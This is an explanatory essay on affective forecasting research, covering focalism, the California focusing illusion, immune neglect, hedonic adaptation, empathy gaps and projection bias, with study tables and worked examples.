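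Some of the error may come from people misreading the question, as Levine and colleagues argue. Wilson and colleagues found that people also mispredict how often they will be in good and bad moods. This is harder to explain as misreading, but the finding comes from only 15 students after one football win.

A later paper, *Cognitive determinants of affective forecasting errors*, describes another exercise that made forecasts less biased. It worked best for people who were most distracted by thoughts about other things in their lives. That fits focalism, because people with the most on their minds should give an event the least attention, so their forecasts should have the most room to improve.

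Focalism may be worse for the distant future, because people imagine distant days more simply than near ones. In a study that Wilson and colleagues cite, people who estimated how they would spend the coming week considered how busy they would be, while people who did the same for a week one year away thought more about how desirable each activity was. Wilson and colleagues knew of no study that had tested this idea directly with forecasts of feelings. They also warn that the events they studied were mild, and that a diary of ordinary activities might do little to correct forecasts about winning the lottery or becoming paralyzed.

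### California and the weight of one feature

People can also concentrate on one part of an experience. *Using emotion to guide decisions* gives the example of people who look forward to watching the sun set over the beach on holiday and forget about sunburn and wet, sandy clothes. People can make a similar mistake when they compare two ways of life.

For *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, Schkade and Kahneman (1998) surveyed 1,993 students at two universities in Southern California and two in the Midwest. Some rated their satisfaction with their own lives, overall and in eleven respects, from −5 to +5. Others predicted the ratings of a student who shared their values and interests but attended one of the other universities. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for California than for the Midwest, after adjustment for differences such as ethnicity. A negative number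 means the Midwest was rated higher.

| Satisfaction with | Gap in students' own ratings | Gap predicted by Midwesterners | Gap predicted by Californians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life overall | 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Overall climate | 2.35 | 3.12 | 2.45 |
| Winter weather | 4.03 | 4.42 | 3.07 |
| Cultural opportunities | 0.10 | 1.27 | 2.12 |
| Personal safety | 0.55 | −0.93 | −0.69 |

Students in both regions expected Californians to be more satisfied with their lives, but Californians and Midwesterners were equally satisfied. The students' predictions about climate were fairly accurate, but they overestimated how much climate would matter to people's satisfaction with their lives as a whole. They also rated climate as more important to the well-being of students in the other region than of students in their own (3.28 versus 3.06 on a 5-point scale). When Schkade and Kahneman adjusted for the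 predicted difference in satisfaction with climate, California's predicted advantage in overall satisfaction was no longer significant. Adjusting for the predicted difference in satisfaction with cultural opportunities had the same effect, although students' own ratings showed no such difference.

Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion, which occurs when people judge a whole while attending to one part of it, and give that part too much weight. Wilson and colleagues treat the focusing illusion and focalism as the same idea, but it helps to distinguish them. The football fans neglected the other events that would follow a game. The students in the California study were comparing two permanent situations, rather than predicting the effects of an event, and gave too much weight to an obvious difference between them.

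The study also shows that people can go on disliking something after it stops influencing how they judge their lives. Midwesterners still disliked their winters, which they rated about four points lower than Californians rated theirs, but they didn't seem to think about winter when they judged their lives as a whole. Even telling half the students that the survey was about how climate affects well-being had no detectable effect on how important they considered climate.

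A rating of life satisfaction depends on what comes to mind when people give it. Schkade and Kahneman describe a study that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The correlation between the answers was .12 when the happiness question came first and .66 when the dating question came first. So Midwesterners might feel worse on many cold mornings without rating their lives any lower. The forecasters were wrong about how satisfied people would say they were, but Schkade and Kahneman's own study didn't measure how people felt from moment to moment.

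Personal contact might reduce the illusion. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known anyone with paraplegia estimated that they were in a bad mood 43 per cent of the time and a good mood 32 per cent. Students with a paraplegic friend or relative estimated 20 per cent bad and 53 per cent good. The researchers didn't measure anyone's actual moods, so this shows only that the two groups had different beliefs.

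People may make such errors partly because they imagine becoming paraplegic instead of being paraplegic. The first weeks are full of reminders of what has changed, but later people spend much of their time thinking about food, gossip and other ordinary things. Schkade and Kahneman conclude that "nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." They add in a footnote that the problem is less severe when people focus on things that really are important.

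### Comparisons that an experience crowds out

Forecasters can also pay too little attention to the experience itself because they are comparing it with something else. In *Consuming experience* (2010), Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues studied this with potato chips. Harvard students either ate the chips and rated how much they enjoyed them, or imagined eating them and predicted their enjoyment. A second food was also present, either one that most people like more than chips, such as chocolate, or one they like less, such as sardines. The table gives average enjoyment on a scale from 0 to 143.

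| The other food | Predicted, with better food | Predicted, with worse food | Reported, with better food | Reported, with worse food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eaten before the chips | 74.6 | 115.4 | 96.9 | 94.4 |
| Eaten after the chips | 48.8 | 101.8 | 102.3 | 114.0 |
| In the room but not eaten | 56.2 | 90.2 | 82.2 | 72.2 |

Forecasters expected chocolate to make the chips less enjoyable and sardines to make them more enjoyable. But the other food made no significant difference to how much people enjoyed the chips when they ate them. Morewedge and colleagues explain that eating takes up attention, so people are less able to compare the food with something else. People who only imagine eating have attention to spare and don't realize that the comparison will be harder once they are eating.

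If so, people should compare again when they have more attention available. In another experiment, students ate a chip whenever a bell rang, every 15 seconds (about the usual pace) or every 45 seconds. At the usual pace, the other food again made no significant difference. At the slow pace, people enjoyed the chips much more beside sardines (107.6) than beside chocolate (75.3). Forecasters predicted a difference at both speeds. People who ate at their own pace also made comparisons when these were easy, such as with a better or worse brand of chips.

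These experiments used between 31 and 119 people, and the p values for the main effects ranged from .026 to .05, close to the usual cutoff for statistical significance, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. Morewedge and colleagues also note that they tested only food, which may take up more attention than a salary or a house does. Some people say they would rather earn $45,000 where everyone else earns $40,000 than $50,000 where everyone else earns $55,000. The potato chip results give some reason to doubt that they would enjoy earning more than others as much as they expect, but people may well think about colleagues' salaries more often than they think about alternative foods such as sardines.

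### When the event keeps hold of attention

Focalism leads people to overestimate an event's effect on their mood only if the event later gets less of their attention than they expected. If Ruth expects her promotion to take up 80 per cent of her attention and it does, her forecast is correct. If she expects 50 per cent and it takes up 90, she underestimates its effect, predicting a mood of 7.0 but having one of 8.6. Similarly, someone who expects to get over a break-up quickly may feel worse than predicted on Valentine's Day, when many things remind them of it.

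Focalism should matter less when people predict their feelings without thinking about any particular event. In the study by Moeck and colleagues, forecasts of the next day's mood were fairly close on average, but people expected far more negative feeling in the coming week than they went on to feel. Focalism therefore can't be the only source of error.

Severe pain is the clearest example of a state that keeps a person's attention. *Pain Demands Attention* (Eccleston and Crombez, 1999) reviews experiments that measure how much pain disrupts a task. In one, chronic pain patients did a simple number task as well as people without pain. In a harder version, patients with intense pain did much worse than people with mild pain or none, and neither their medication nor emotional state explained the difference.

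Pain holds attention partly because it is new. When students had to tell high tones from low ones while receiving painful electric shocks, the disruption was greatest just after the pain began. It shrank as the shocks were repeated but didn't disappear. Threat also makes pain more distracting. In another experiment, mild shocks disrupted students more if they had been warned that very painful ones might follow. A promotion soon stops being new and poses no threat, so a person can stop thinking about it more easily than about a pain that might signal an injury.

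Not every experiment finds this effect. In the first experiment of *Pain and attention* (2006), people searched for visual targets during painful or neutral cold, and the pain didn't affect their performance. But the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) describes a study that tested the same people with and without a headache. With a headache, they were less accurate at remembering letters and switching between tasks, and slower at a task that required ignoring distractions. The effect seems to depend on the pain and on how demanding the task is.

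These experiments measured performance on short tasks, not how much attention pain takes up over months. Still, they suggest that it may be reasonable to expect severe, lasting pain to dominate one's days. For other lasting states, including permanent bliss, the size of the error also depends on how much attention the state would continue to hold.

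## Immune neglect and unforeseen adaptation

A person can keep thinking about a disappointment and still feel better than expected, because they come to see it differently. A man who loses his job may decide within a month that his manager was a bully and the commute was ruining his health. He still thinks about the job as often as ever, but losing it no longer seems such a disaster.

Psychologists call the mental processes behind this the psychological immune system. Gilbert and Ebert (2002), in *Decisions and Revisions*, use the metaphor for a large group of processes that researchers had studied under names such as self-deception, ego defense and positive illusion. After an election, for instance, voters notice strengths in the winner they had opposed, and high school students rejected by a college suddenly see its faults.

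Immune neglect is the claim that people rationalize bad outcomes, don't foresee that they will, and therefore make forecasts that are too gloomy. Evidence for one part of this claim isn't necessarily evidence for the others. Someone could forecast their feelings accurately because they expected to rationalize a bad outcome. Someone who didn't expect to might still be too gloomy for another reason, such as focalism.

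Simple arithmetic shows how researchers can test the claims together. Suppose a setback would lower people's mood by D points if they didn't reinterpret it. Rationalizing restores r points, but they expect it to restore only e. They predict a drop of D − e and experience a drop of D − r, so they overestimate the drop by r − e. If D is 4, r is 3 and e is 1, they predict a drop of 3 points and experience a drop of 1. Suppose a researcher then makes the setback easier to explain away, which raises r. If people don't notice the difference, e stays the same and the error grows by the same amount as r. If focalism affects both versions of the setback equally, it can't explain that growth.

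### Bad news that is easy to dismiss

Two of the 1998 experiments by Gilbert and colleagues used this design. In one, which Gilbert and Ebert summarize, people received the same unflattering description of their personality from either a computer or a clinician. Those who got it from the computer were less distressed, presumably because a machine's diagnosis is easier to dismiss than a trained professional's. But people who only predicted their reactions expected to be equally upset in both cases.

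The difference between the two groups of recipients is evidence that people rationalize, and the lack of a difference between the forecasts is evidence that they don't foresee it. However, nobody observed the rationalizing directly. Criticism from a computer might hurt less because no other person has seen the recipient's faults. The researchers may therefore have changed D as well as r in the formula.

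The other experiment involved rejection for a job. Some applicants believed that a single interviewer had turned them down, and others that a panel had. It is easier to blame one person's prejudice or poor judgment than to dismiss several people's opinions. Forecasters again expected to feel equally bad in both cases, but minutes after the rejection, applicants who could blame one interviewer felt better than those rejected by a panel. The experiment tests whether people recover faster when they can easily explain away a rejection, and whether they expect to, but it can't show that they were wrong to explain it away. A panel's verdict is better evidence that someone is unsuitable, so some of the applicants may have been reasoning correctly rather than rationalizing. Even if they were, the forecasters still failed to predict that the two groups would feel different.

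The newspaper article about the baby's death, from the same set of experiments, produced a similar pattern. Forecasters overestimated the rise in their distress by 2.09 points when careless adults were to blame and by 1.08 when nobody was. Immune neglect would explain this difference if a death is easier to make sense of when someone is at fault. Distraction alone doesn't explain why one error was about twice as large as the other, because readers answered the two distracting questions in both versions.

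People may find it hard to foresee that they will rationalize an event, even when they try to imagine it happening. Gilbert and Ebert mention unpublished data from people who heard that someone might have written a negative assessment of them and then pretended that this had happened. People who actually received such an assessment tended to discount it and criticize its source, but those who were pretending did not.

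### Choices that can't be reversed

People who can return a disappointing purchase have less need to come to terms with it. Gilbert and Ebert therefore expected people to rationalize most when they are stuck with an outcome. In their example, someone who buys a small sports car and can't return it may come to enjoy how snug it is, while a buyer with a refund period keeps wondering whether it is too cramped.

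They tested this by offering a photography course to Harvard students. Each student took 12 photographs of things that mattered to them at the university, learned to print two, and then had to give one away. Some heard they could swap the prints during the next few days, and others heard their choice was final. About three days later, 25 of the students rated how much they preferred the print they had kept. Another 30 had predicted this rating just after choosing.

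Students whose choice was final grew fonder of their print, relative to the other one, than students who could still swap (p = .03). The forecasters had expected the chance to swap to make no difference. Only one student asked for a swap, and the researchers left that student out of the analysis. The difference between the groups seemed to persist after the chance to swap had expired, but it was then just short of statistical significance (p = .06).

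Attention doesn't seem to explain the result. The two groups reported thinking about their prints about equally often, averaging 5.45 and 5.25 on a 9-point scale. The students also didn't seem to notice the effect, since those who could swap were no less content with their situation than those who couldn't. With so few people, though, the study could easily have missed small differences.

A more serious flaw in the experiment was that the students knew before choosing whether their choice would be final, so those who couldn't change their minds may have chosen more carefully. Gilbert and Ebert ruled this out in a second experiment with 60 students, who ranked nine art posters and then chose between copies of the ones they had ranked third and fourth. After they had chosen, the experimenter told some that they could exchange the poster at any time in the next month and others that they couldn't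 exchange it. Fifteen minutes later, only the students who couldn't exchange their poster ranked it higher than before. Forecasters again expected no difference between the groups.

The effect of changeability in this experiment was at the usual cutoff for statistical significance (p = .05), and 22 of the 60 students chose the poster they had ranked lower, so many of them can't have had a strong preference. The experiments also measured how much students liked a picture, and a student who moves a poster up a ranking isn't necessarily happier. Together, the experiments are modest evidence that people like something slightly more when they can't reverse their choice, and fairly consistent evidence that people don't expect this.

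When the researchers described the poster experiment to 89 other students, 66 per cent said they would prefer the version that allowed exchanges, where people had ended up liking their posters less. That preference isn't always a mistake. Gilbert and Ebert point out that the chance to change one's mind is valuable when a decision could turn out very badly, as with a job or a marriage, and that people may also enjoy knowing they have it.

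The posters and prints were only slightly less than ideal, so the psychological immune system can apparently respond even to small disappointments. Forecasters can therefore underestimate how much people will like an outcome, as they did for the students whose choice was final.

### Predicted and felt losses

Most people refuse a bet on a coin toss unless they could win about twice as much as they could lose. This reluctance, called loss aversion, seems sensible if a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. In *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error* (2006), Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues tested whether losses do hurt more.

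In their first experiment, 54 people either played a computer gambling game or watched it and predicted how they would have felt if they had played. The players started with $5, and the researchers arranged for them to finish either $4 up or $4 down. The forecasters expected the loss to lower their happiness more than the gain would raise it. But over the two minutes after the game, the winners were no happier than the losers. The forecasters had clearly overestimated how bad losing would feel, and there was weaker evidence that they overestimated how good winning would feel.

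The second experiment compared forecasts and feelings in the same people. Fifty-one students received $5 and then predicted how they would feel after a coin toss that would either win them another $5 or cost them $3. The researchers had offered similar bets to a separate group of 21 people, and 16 had refused to risk $3. The students expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5. But the losers felt better than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later, and the winners felt about as good as they had predicted.

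Kermer and colleagues also asked 27 of the students what they expected to have on their minds ten minutes after the toss, and later asked what they had actually thought about. The table shows the answers of those who lost.

| Thought | Predicted it | Reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Disappointment at losing | 63% | 29% |
| Still being $2 ahead | 42% | 75% |

This is more direct evidence of immune neglect than the computer and the clinician provide, because it shows both the consoling thought and people's failure to expect it. But it comes from only 12 losers, and the two people who classified the predictions of disappointment agreed only 67 per cent of the time. The study also didn't test whether the consoling thought caused the better mood, and losers who were already more cheerful may have found it easier to think of the bright side.

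The experiment also gives some support to Wilson and Gilbert in their dispute with Levine and colleagues about the strength of feelings. The losers rated their feelings straight after the toss, before they had much time to be distracted, and were already happier than they had predicted. But the question was about their feelings in general rather than about the loss.

The money had come from the experimenter, so losers had an easy consolation that people who lose their own savings don't have. Kermer and colleagues reply that people quickly come to treat such money as their own, and that the losers had not foreseen how much they would use the consolation. They accept that large losses may hurt more than equal gains please. They think people exaggerate the difference even then, but they tested this only with a few dollars.

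People have trouble learning from their mistakes in predicting how losses will feel. Rationalizing is hard to notice, and a person would also have to recognize that a new situation resembles an old one and remember accurately how the old one felt. Kermer and colleagues suggest that learning is more likely when someone has many similar losses in a short time, as a frequent gambler does.

### When the feeling fades by itself

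Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a feeling while its cause continues. A woman who moves next to a bakery may love the smell in March and hardly notice it by June, even though her opinion of bakeries hasn't changed and she had nothing to explain away. Adaptation can therefore dull pleasures as well as pains.

The two processes can overlap. Wilson and Gilbert argued in 2005 that people fail to foresee how quickly they will make sense of what happens to them, especially when it is bad. Making sense of a divorce might involve finding excuses, but it might also just make the divorce familiar. The Happier Lives Institute treats immune neglect and unforeseen adaptation as nearly the same thing. It is better to keep them separate because, of the two, only unforeseen adaptation gives a reason to think that people overestimate how long a pleasure will last.

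Kahneman and Snell (1992), in *Predicting a changing taste*, asked people to predict how much they would like something after trying it repeatedly, then compared the predictions with how their liking changed. People predicted the changes poorly and underestimated how much they would adapt. This mistake can occur even when there is no misfortune to rationalize, such as when someone buys a month's supply of a favorite dessert.

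People can also expect too much from a major improvement. The Happier Lives Institute describes a 2008 study in which Smith and colleagues asked kidney patients to predict their quality of life a year after a transplant, on a scale from 0 to 100. The patients expected a gain of about 25 points and got about 15. Afterwards, they remembered their lives before the operation as much worse than they had reported at the time. This could keep them from learning how far off their forecasts had been, because it makes the improvement seem larger.

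Some of the best-known evidence on adaptation to illness comes from people on hemodialysis, in which a machine filters the blood because the kidneys no longer can. In a 2005 study that the Happier Lives Institute reports, Riis and colleagues compared the moods of patients and healthy people on a scale from −2 to +2. Each group also predicted its mood in the other's position.

| Group | Own mood | Predicted mood in the other position |
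|---|---|---|
| Patients | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Healthy people | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Healthy people expected dialysis to lower their mood by 1.2 points, but the patients' mood was only 0.1 points lower than theirs. The study also questioned patients, who expected to be 0.5 points happier if they were healthy, again far more than the actual gap. They must have known what dialysis is like, so a lack of information can't be the whole explanation. Focalism may have contributed, because a question about being healthy can lead a patient to think about needles and afternoons lost to treatment.

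The study doesn't prove that each patient's mood fell and then recovered, because it compared different people. Mood is also only one measure of how illness affects people's lives. A 15-point gain in quality of life after a transplant suggests that kidney disease makes life considerably worse in some respects, even if everyday mood stays much the same.

The results are similar for some other illnesses. According to the Happier Lives Institute, Walsh and Ayton (2009) found that healthy people rated their happiness at 6.3 on a scale from 1 to 9, and people with a chronic condition such as diabetes, asthma or epilepsy rated theirs at 5.9. This difference could be due to chance. Healthy people had expected people with such conditions to be at 3.9.

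Irreversibility may help people adapt to illness, as it did with posters. Smith and colleagues (2009) studied people after an ostomy, an operation that diverts the bowel to an opening in the abdomen. Those whose operation could be reversed had better prospects but were less satisfied with their lives than those whose operation was permanent. The Happier Lives Institute attributes this to people adapting better when they couldn't change their condition. But doctors had decided who got which operation, so people waiting for a reversal may differ from the others in their illness, their treatment or how long they have lived with the ostomy.

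### Feelings that fade little

The Happier Lives Institute states that people adapt almost completely to most changes in their circumstances. This seems too strong, since the Institute also lists unemployment, the death of a spouse and some disabilities among the events that can affect happiness for a long time. People may adapt least to conditions that keep demanding attention, such as severe pain. In depression, the low mood itself is the problem, so it may leave no part of the day unaffected.

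The evidence on chronic pain is mixed. The Happier Lives Institute cites Graham, Higuera and Lora (2011), who found that people with chronic pain were less satisfied with their lives than people with severe physical impairments. It also cites Mukuria and Brazier (2013), who found that symptoms of depression and anxiety were much more strongly associated with unhappiness than extreme pain was.

For depression, part of the association is true by definition, because low mood is one of the symptoms doctors use to diagnose it. If researchers compare people who are depressed now with people who became paraplegic years ago, the depressed group will look as if it has failed to adapt, because anyone who recovered no longer counts as depressed. Still, many people stay depressed for a long time, and forecasters seem to misjudge this. Greene, Sturm and Evelo (2016) found that people expected adaptation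 to be more likely for depression than for paraplegia, but the Happier Lives Institute reports that the opposite is true.

A person who judges a condition by its first weeks can therefore rank two conditions in the wrong order. Suppose an accident lowers someone's mood by 6 points, but the drop halves every three months. A persistent backache lowers it by only 2 points and never fades. Adding up the lost mood over ten years, as Kahneman and colleagues proposed for total experience, gives the following totals:

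Accident: 6 × 3 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 26 point-months

Backache: 2 × 120 = 240 point-months

The accident is three times as bad at the start, but the backache does about nine times as much total harm, measured in point-months (one point-month is a mood one point lower for one month). Someone who expects both feelings to fade at the same rate will think the accident is three times as bad overall. They could overestimate how long the accident's effects last and still underestimate the harm from the backache.

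The numbers are invented, and the Happier Lives Institute itself describes the idea that people underestimate mild but lasting conditions as speculation that fits related research. In 2004, Gilbert and others proposed another reason people might underestimate them, the region-beta paradox, in which intense feelings sometimes pass sooner than mild ones. If a serious insult ends a friendship, the insulted person may soon decide that they are better off without the friend. A small daily irritation never seems important enough to deal with, so it can continue for years.

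These errors matter outside psychology because governments use forecasts of feelings to decide how to spend money. Health officials often compare treatments by quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by how good people judge it to be. People who make these judgments without having had the illness may give too much weight to conditions that are frightening at first and too little to depression. *Predicting Future Feelings* raises the same concern about surveys on transportation safety and the environment, although it considers the great majority of people's predictions reasonably accurate.

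### Which of Ruth's forecasts could be wrong

Immune neglect can distort a forecast only if the outcome is at least somewhat disappointing and the person is able to reinterpret it. A depressed person may be unable to find the consoling thought that came easily to the students who lost $3. Similarly, people can fail to foresee adaptation only if the feeling actually fades.

Ruth's treatment meets neither condition, at least for the bliss itself. There is no bad feeling to explain away, and the good feeling doesn't fade. If she usually forgets that pleasures wear off, that habit won't cause an error here.

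She could make the opposite mistake. All her past pleasures have faded, so she may find it hard to imagine one that doesn't, even if she accepts that this one won't. Suppose the treatment would raise her mood by 4 points for forty years, a total of 160 point-years. If she pictures the improvement halving every year, she will expect a total of only about 6. None of these experiments tested whether people make this mistake about a pleasure they know is permanent.

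Immune neglect could still affect how she expects to feel about the decision. If she accepts, she may come to approve of a treatment she can't undo, whatever she thinks of it now. If she refuses and the doctor never repeats the offer, she may be wrong to expect lifelong regret, because she may grow fonder of an ordinary life she can't exchange, as the students did of their posters.

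## When people underestimate: empathy gaps and projection of the present

People can also underestimate how strong a feeling will be. A man who has just had lunch agrees without much thought to fast the next day, and by the following evening he is miserable. Psychologists call this an empathy gap, in which a person in one bodily or emotional state has trouble judging the force of another. They often call states such as hunger, fear and craving "hot" and their absence "cold". *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* lists studies that found such gaps for thirst, embarrassment and craving. In one, smokers who weren't craving a cigarette underestimated how much they would value one later, when they were craving it.

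### Craving and a dose five days away

*Addicts underestimate the power of their own craving* (Jarrett, 2007) describes an experiment by Badger, Loewenstein and colleagues with 13 people who had been dependent on heroin. For eight weeks they took buprenorphine, a heroin substitute, on a controlled schedule. During that time they made real choices between an extra dose and various sums of money, to be received five days later, when their next regular dose would be overdue. Sometimes they chose just before taking a dose, while they were craving it, and sometimes just after.

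People who were craving valued the later dose at a median of $60, but people who had just taken a dose valued it at $35. They would be in the same condition five days later either way, so their current state should have made no difference. Impatience can't easily explain the gap, because the money would arrive on the same day as the dose. People who were craving valued an immediate extra dose at $75.

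The researchers concluded that people who aren't deprived underestimate the effects of deprivation. The $75 figure supports this, since it comes from people who were craving the drug when they chose. But the study measured what people would give up for a dose, not how they expected to feel. Someone in treatment may value a dose less when calm because they want to use less of the drug, even if they know exactly how strong the craving will be.

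The sample was also very small, and studies of this kind can lose many participants. *Deprivation Has Inconsistent Effects on Delay Discounting* describes a similar buprenorphine study in which 13 people finished and another 13 dropped out because they didn't return or couldn't provide drug-free urine samples. People who finish such a study may handle craving better than those who don't.

There is separate evidence that craving changes what people want. In *A neuroeconomic signature of opioid craving*, methadone patients bid more for drug-related items when their craving was stronger. This doesn't show that they would have failed to predict the change.

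### The pain of being left out

Loran Nordgren, Kasia Banas and Geoff MacDonald looked for an empathy gap in social pain, using a computer game in which people throw a virtual ball to each other. Kellogg Insight's *Downplaying Social Pain* (2011) describes their five experiments. Participants thought they were playing with two other people, but a computer controlled both. Some participants received a third of the throws, while others received only a tenth and so felt excluded.

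In the first experiment, players who had been excluded then rated being left out of a party and being turned down for a date as more unpleasant than other people did. Their ratings of events involving disappointment, anger or fear didn't differ. In the second experiment, some players who had received their share of throws heard that the game was an intelligence test and that they had scored below average. They didn't rate rejection as more painful, so an unpleasant experience of another kind doesn't seem to be enough to produce the effect.

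These two experiments don't show which group was right, since the excluded players might have been exaggerating because they were hurt. The third experiment is a better test because it compared an excluded player's own rating of the pain with the guess of someone who had watched the game. Observers who thought they were on a different team from the player guessed too low. Observers who thought they were on the same team gave ratings that didn't differ detectably from the player's own. This is good evidence that people can underestimate another person's social pain, but the experiment didn't test whether they underestimate their own future pain.

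People may underestimate their own past pain too. A week after the game, excluded players remembered their mood as better than they had reported at the time, while included players remembered theirs accurately. But the people Moeck and colleagues studied remembered their days as worse than they had reported, so memory doesn't always make bad experiences seem milder. Memory may soften a short, sharp pain but not the general mood of a day, though neither study tested this.

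Experience may do little to close an empathy gap. Nordgren told Kellogg Insight that even women who have given birth several times often plan to do without anesthesia and then ask for it during labor.

The gap can also affect how people treat others. In the last experiment, middle school teachers played the game and then read about a boy bullying a girl. Teachers who had just been excluded thought the bullying was more painful for her than the other teachers did, and wanted more support for her and a harsher punishment for the bully.

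### A formula for projecting present tastes

Projection bias is the tendency to predict that one's future tastes will resemble one's present tastes more than they will. The standard formula for it comes from Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, published in 2003. They propose that people usually know in which direction their tastes will change but underestimate how far. The simplest version is:

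predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility by present tastes

Utility here means how much the person values or enjoys something. The number α measures the strength of the bias, from 0, where the prediction is correct, to 1, where the person assumes their tastes won't change at all.

Suppose a hungry woman is shopping for food that she will eat when she is full. A box of pastries would be worth 80 to her now but will be worth only 20 then. If α is 0.4, she predicts a value of 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 44, so she will buy the pastries at any price below 44, even though they will be worth only 20 to her when she eats them.

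If she shops after lunch for a day when she will be hungry, she makes the opposite mistake. The pastries will be worth 80, but she predicts 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56. In both cases, her error is α times the difference between the two values, or 0.4 × 60 = 24. Projection bias therefore leads people to underestimate desires that are stronger than their present ones and overestimate weaker ones.

Loewenstein and colleagues illustrate this with a 1998 experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, who asked office workers to choose a snack to receive a week later. The workers chose either right after lunch or late in the afternoon, and would receive the snack at one of those times. The table shows how many chose an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar, over fruit.

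| State when choosing | Would be hungry when the snack arrived | Would be full when the snack arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

If the 78 and 26 per cent show what people really want when hungry and when full, the other two groups adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. People who were full went from 26 to 56 per cent, when a complete adjustment would have taken them to 78. Everyone has been hungry many times, so lack of experience can't explain the mistake.

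Ownership also changes tastes. In an experiment with coffee mugs, people who had been given one asked for $6.37 on average to sell it, while people without one offered $1.85. Buyers guessed that sellers would ask $4.39, and sellers guessed that buyers would offer $3.93, even though the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A similar study found the same error in people's predictions about themselves. They imagined owning a mug and predicted their selling price, then set a higher price once they had it.

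If we treat these results as utilities, α is 0.42 for the workers who chose when full, 0.31 for those who chose when hungry, and about 0.45 for the buyers and sellers of mugs. For the buprenorphine patients, α would be about 0.42 if an extra dose were worth nothing to someone who had just taken one. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the workers' figures come from percentages and the others from dollar amounts. Loewenstein and colleagues consider a single α too restrictive as a general rule, because it implies that a person is as bad at predicting cocaine addiction as at predicting thirst, and that hungry people predict fullness as badly as full people predict hunger.

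### Where the formula fits and where it fails

The "state" in the formula can also be how accustomed a person is to something. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a study in which healthy people predicted a quality of life of 0.39 on long-term dialysis, on a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health. Patients reported 0.56. The healthy people may have judged dialysis partly by the tastes of someone who isn't used to it. Projection bias can thus explain why people overestimate the harm from an illness and underestimate a craving.

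Loewenstein and colleagues report that when researchers tried to broaden healthy people's attention to the rest of a patient's life, their estimates of patients' quality of life fell and became less accurate. This is evidence against focalism, a competing explanation for the dialysis result. Asking people to think carefully about adaptation could bring their estimates closer to what patients reported.

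Noise doesn't seem to fit the formula. People expect to get used to it, but some studies suggest that they become more irritated over time. Someone who moves next to a busy road may therefore expect the noise to bother them less after a year, then find that it bothers them more. The formula can't produce this mistake, because its predictions always lie between the person's present reaction and their future one. Loewenstein and colleagues know of no other evidence that clearly contradicts their account. However, any prediction between those two reactions fits some value of α, so agreement with the formula is fairly weak support for it.

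Projection bias can also have a larger effect when people get several chances to decide. Someone whose enthusiasm for camping changes with the weather may overvalue a tent on sunny days and undervalue it on wet ones. With one chance to buy, they are equally likely to make either mistake. But if they pass the shop every day, one sunny day is enough for them to buy a tent they won't use, and returning it is harder than buying it. Economists have since studied the bias outside the laboratory, and the reading list in *Projection bias* includes research on catalog orders, gym attendance, and the housing and car markets.

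### Pleasures that people don't expect

People sometimes underestimate how much they will enjoy things they would rather avoid. Moeck and colleagues cite research by Epley and Schroeder, who found that people underestimate how positive they will feel when they interact with strangers. Similarly, *The hedonic expectancy gap* (Burge, 2026) cites a study in which people consistently felt better after exercising than they had expected.

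Burge proposes that some people who seem uninterested in changing their habits do want to change, but expect the first attempt to feel worse than it would. He suggests an untested treatment in which they predict how a short trial will feel, try it, and rate it immediately afterward. He warns that exercise may be a special case, because it has immediate physical effects and people may feel a rebound when it ends.

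Mistakes like these could last a long time because people who make them don't find out. A woman who expects too much of a restaurant will go there and be disappointed. If she expects too little of a conversation with the passenger next to her, she will keep reading her book and never learn that she would have enjoyed it. Underestimates may therefore be most common for experiences that people can easily avoid. Many low expectations are presumably correct, though, so people wouldn't necessarily enjoy most of the things they avoid.

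### Expecting weaker feelings in the future

In *Future anhedonia and time discounting*, Kassam, Gilbert and colleagues (2008) proposed that people expect their feelings about an event to be weaker if it happens later, a belief they called future anhedonia. This belief could partly explain time discounting, the tendency to value a benefit less when it is further away. People who think $20 will please them less in three months than it would today have a reason to prefer the money now.

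Houser and Baghdady's *Predicting Present and Future Affect* gives the data from one of the experiments, in which 65 people rated how happy they would be to receive a $25 Starbucks gift card now and in the future, on a scale from 1 to 9. Twenty-two expected to be happier now, one expected to be happier in the future, and 42 expected no difference. The average difference was about 0.9 points, but it came from only a third of the participants. Even fewer people changed the price they would pay for the card, with 52 of the 65 naming the same price for both times.

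One possible explanation is that people are less excited by a future gift because they see it coming. To test this, Kassam and colleagues asked other people about finding an expected or unexpected $20 in their mailbox. They concluded that such alternative explanations didn't account for the result.

The gift card experiment compared two predictions and did not measure how people felt when they got the card. Suppose a man predicts a happiness of 8 if he gets the card today and 7 if he gets it in three months, but would actually feel 6 either time. He shows future anhedonia because he expects to be less happy if the card comes later. Yet he overestimates his happiness in both cases, and his prediction for the later card is more accurate. The experiment is therefore evidence that some people expect weaker feelings later, but not that they underestimate those feelings. The gifts were also small,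 and Houser and Baghdady suspect that some participants misunderstood the question about price.

### Sad stories and delayed prizes

Ebert and Meyvis did compare forecasts with feelings in the working paper *Psychological distance in hedonic prediction and consumption*. Psychological distance is how remote an event seems, whether because it is far away in time or space, happens to someone else, or isn't real. In their first experiment, 52 students read about a girl who dies of meningitis. Some learned beforehand either that the story was true or that it was fictional, and then rated how sad, distressed and absorbed it had made them. The forecasters read the same story without this information and predicted how they would have reacted with it. A second experiment, with 249 students, used a true story about a student who died in a dormitory fire, either recently or ten years ago. The table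 gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Story | Predicted reaction | Reported reaction |
|---|---|---|
| True | 6.28 | 5.79 |
| Fictional | 3.79 | 6.18 |
| Recent | 6.23 | 5.48 |
| Ten years old | 5.60 | 5.80 |

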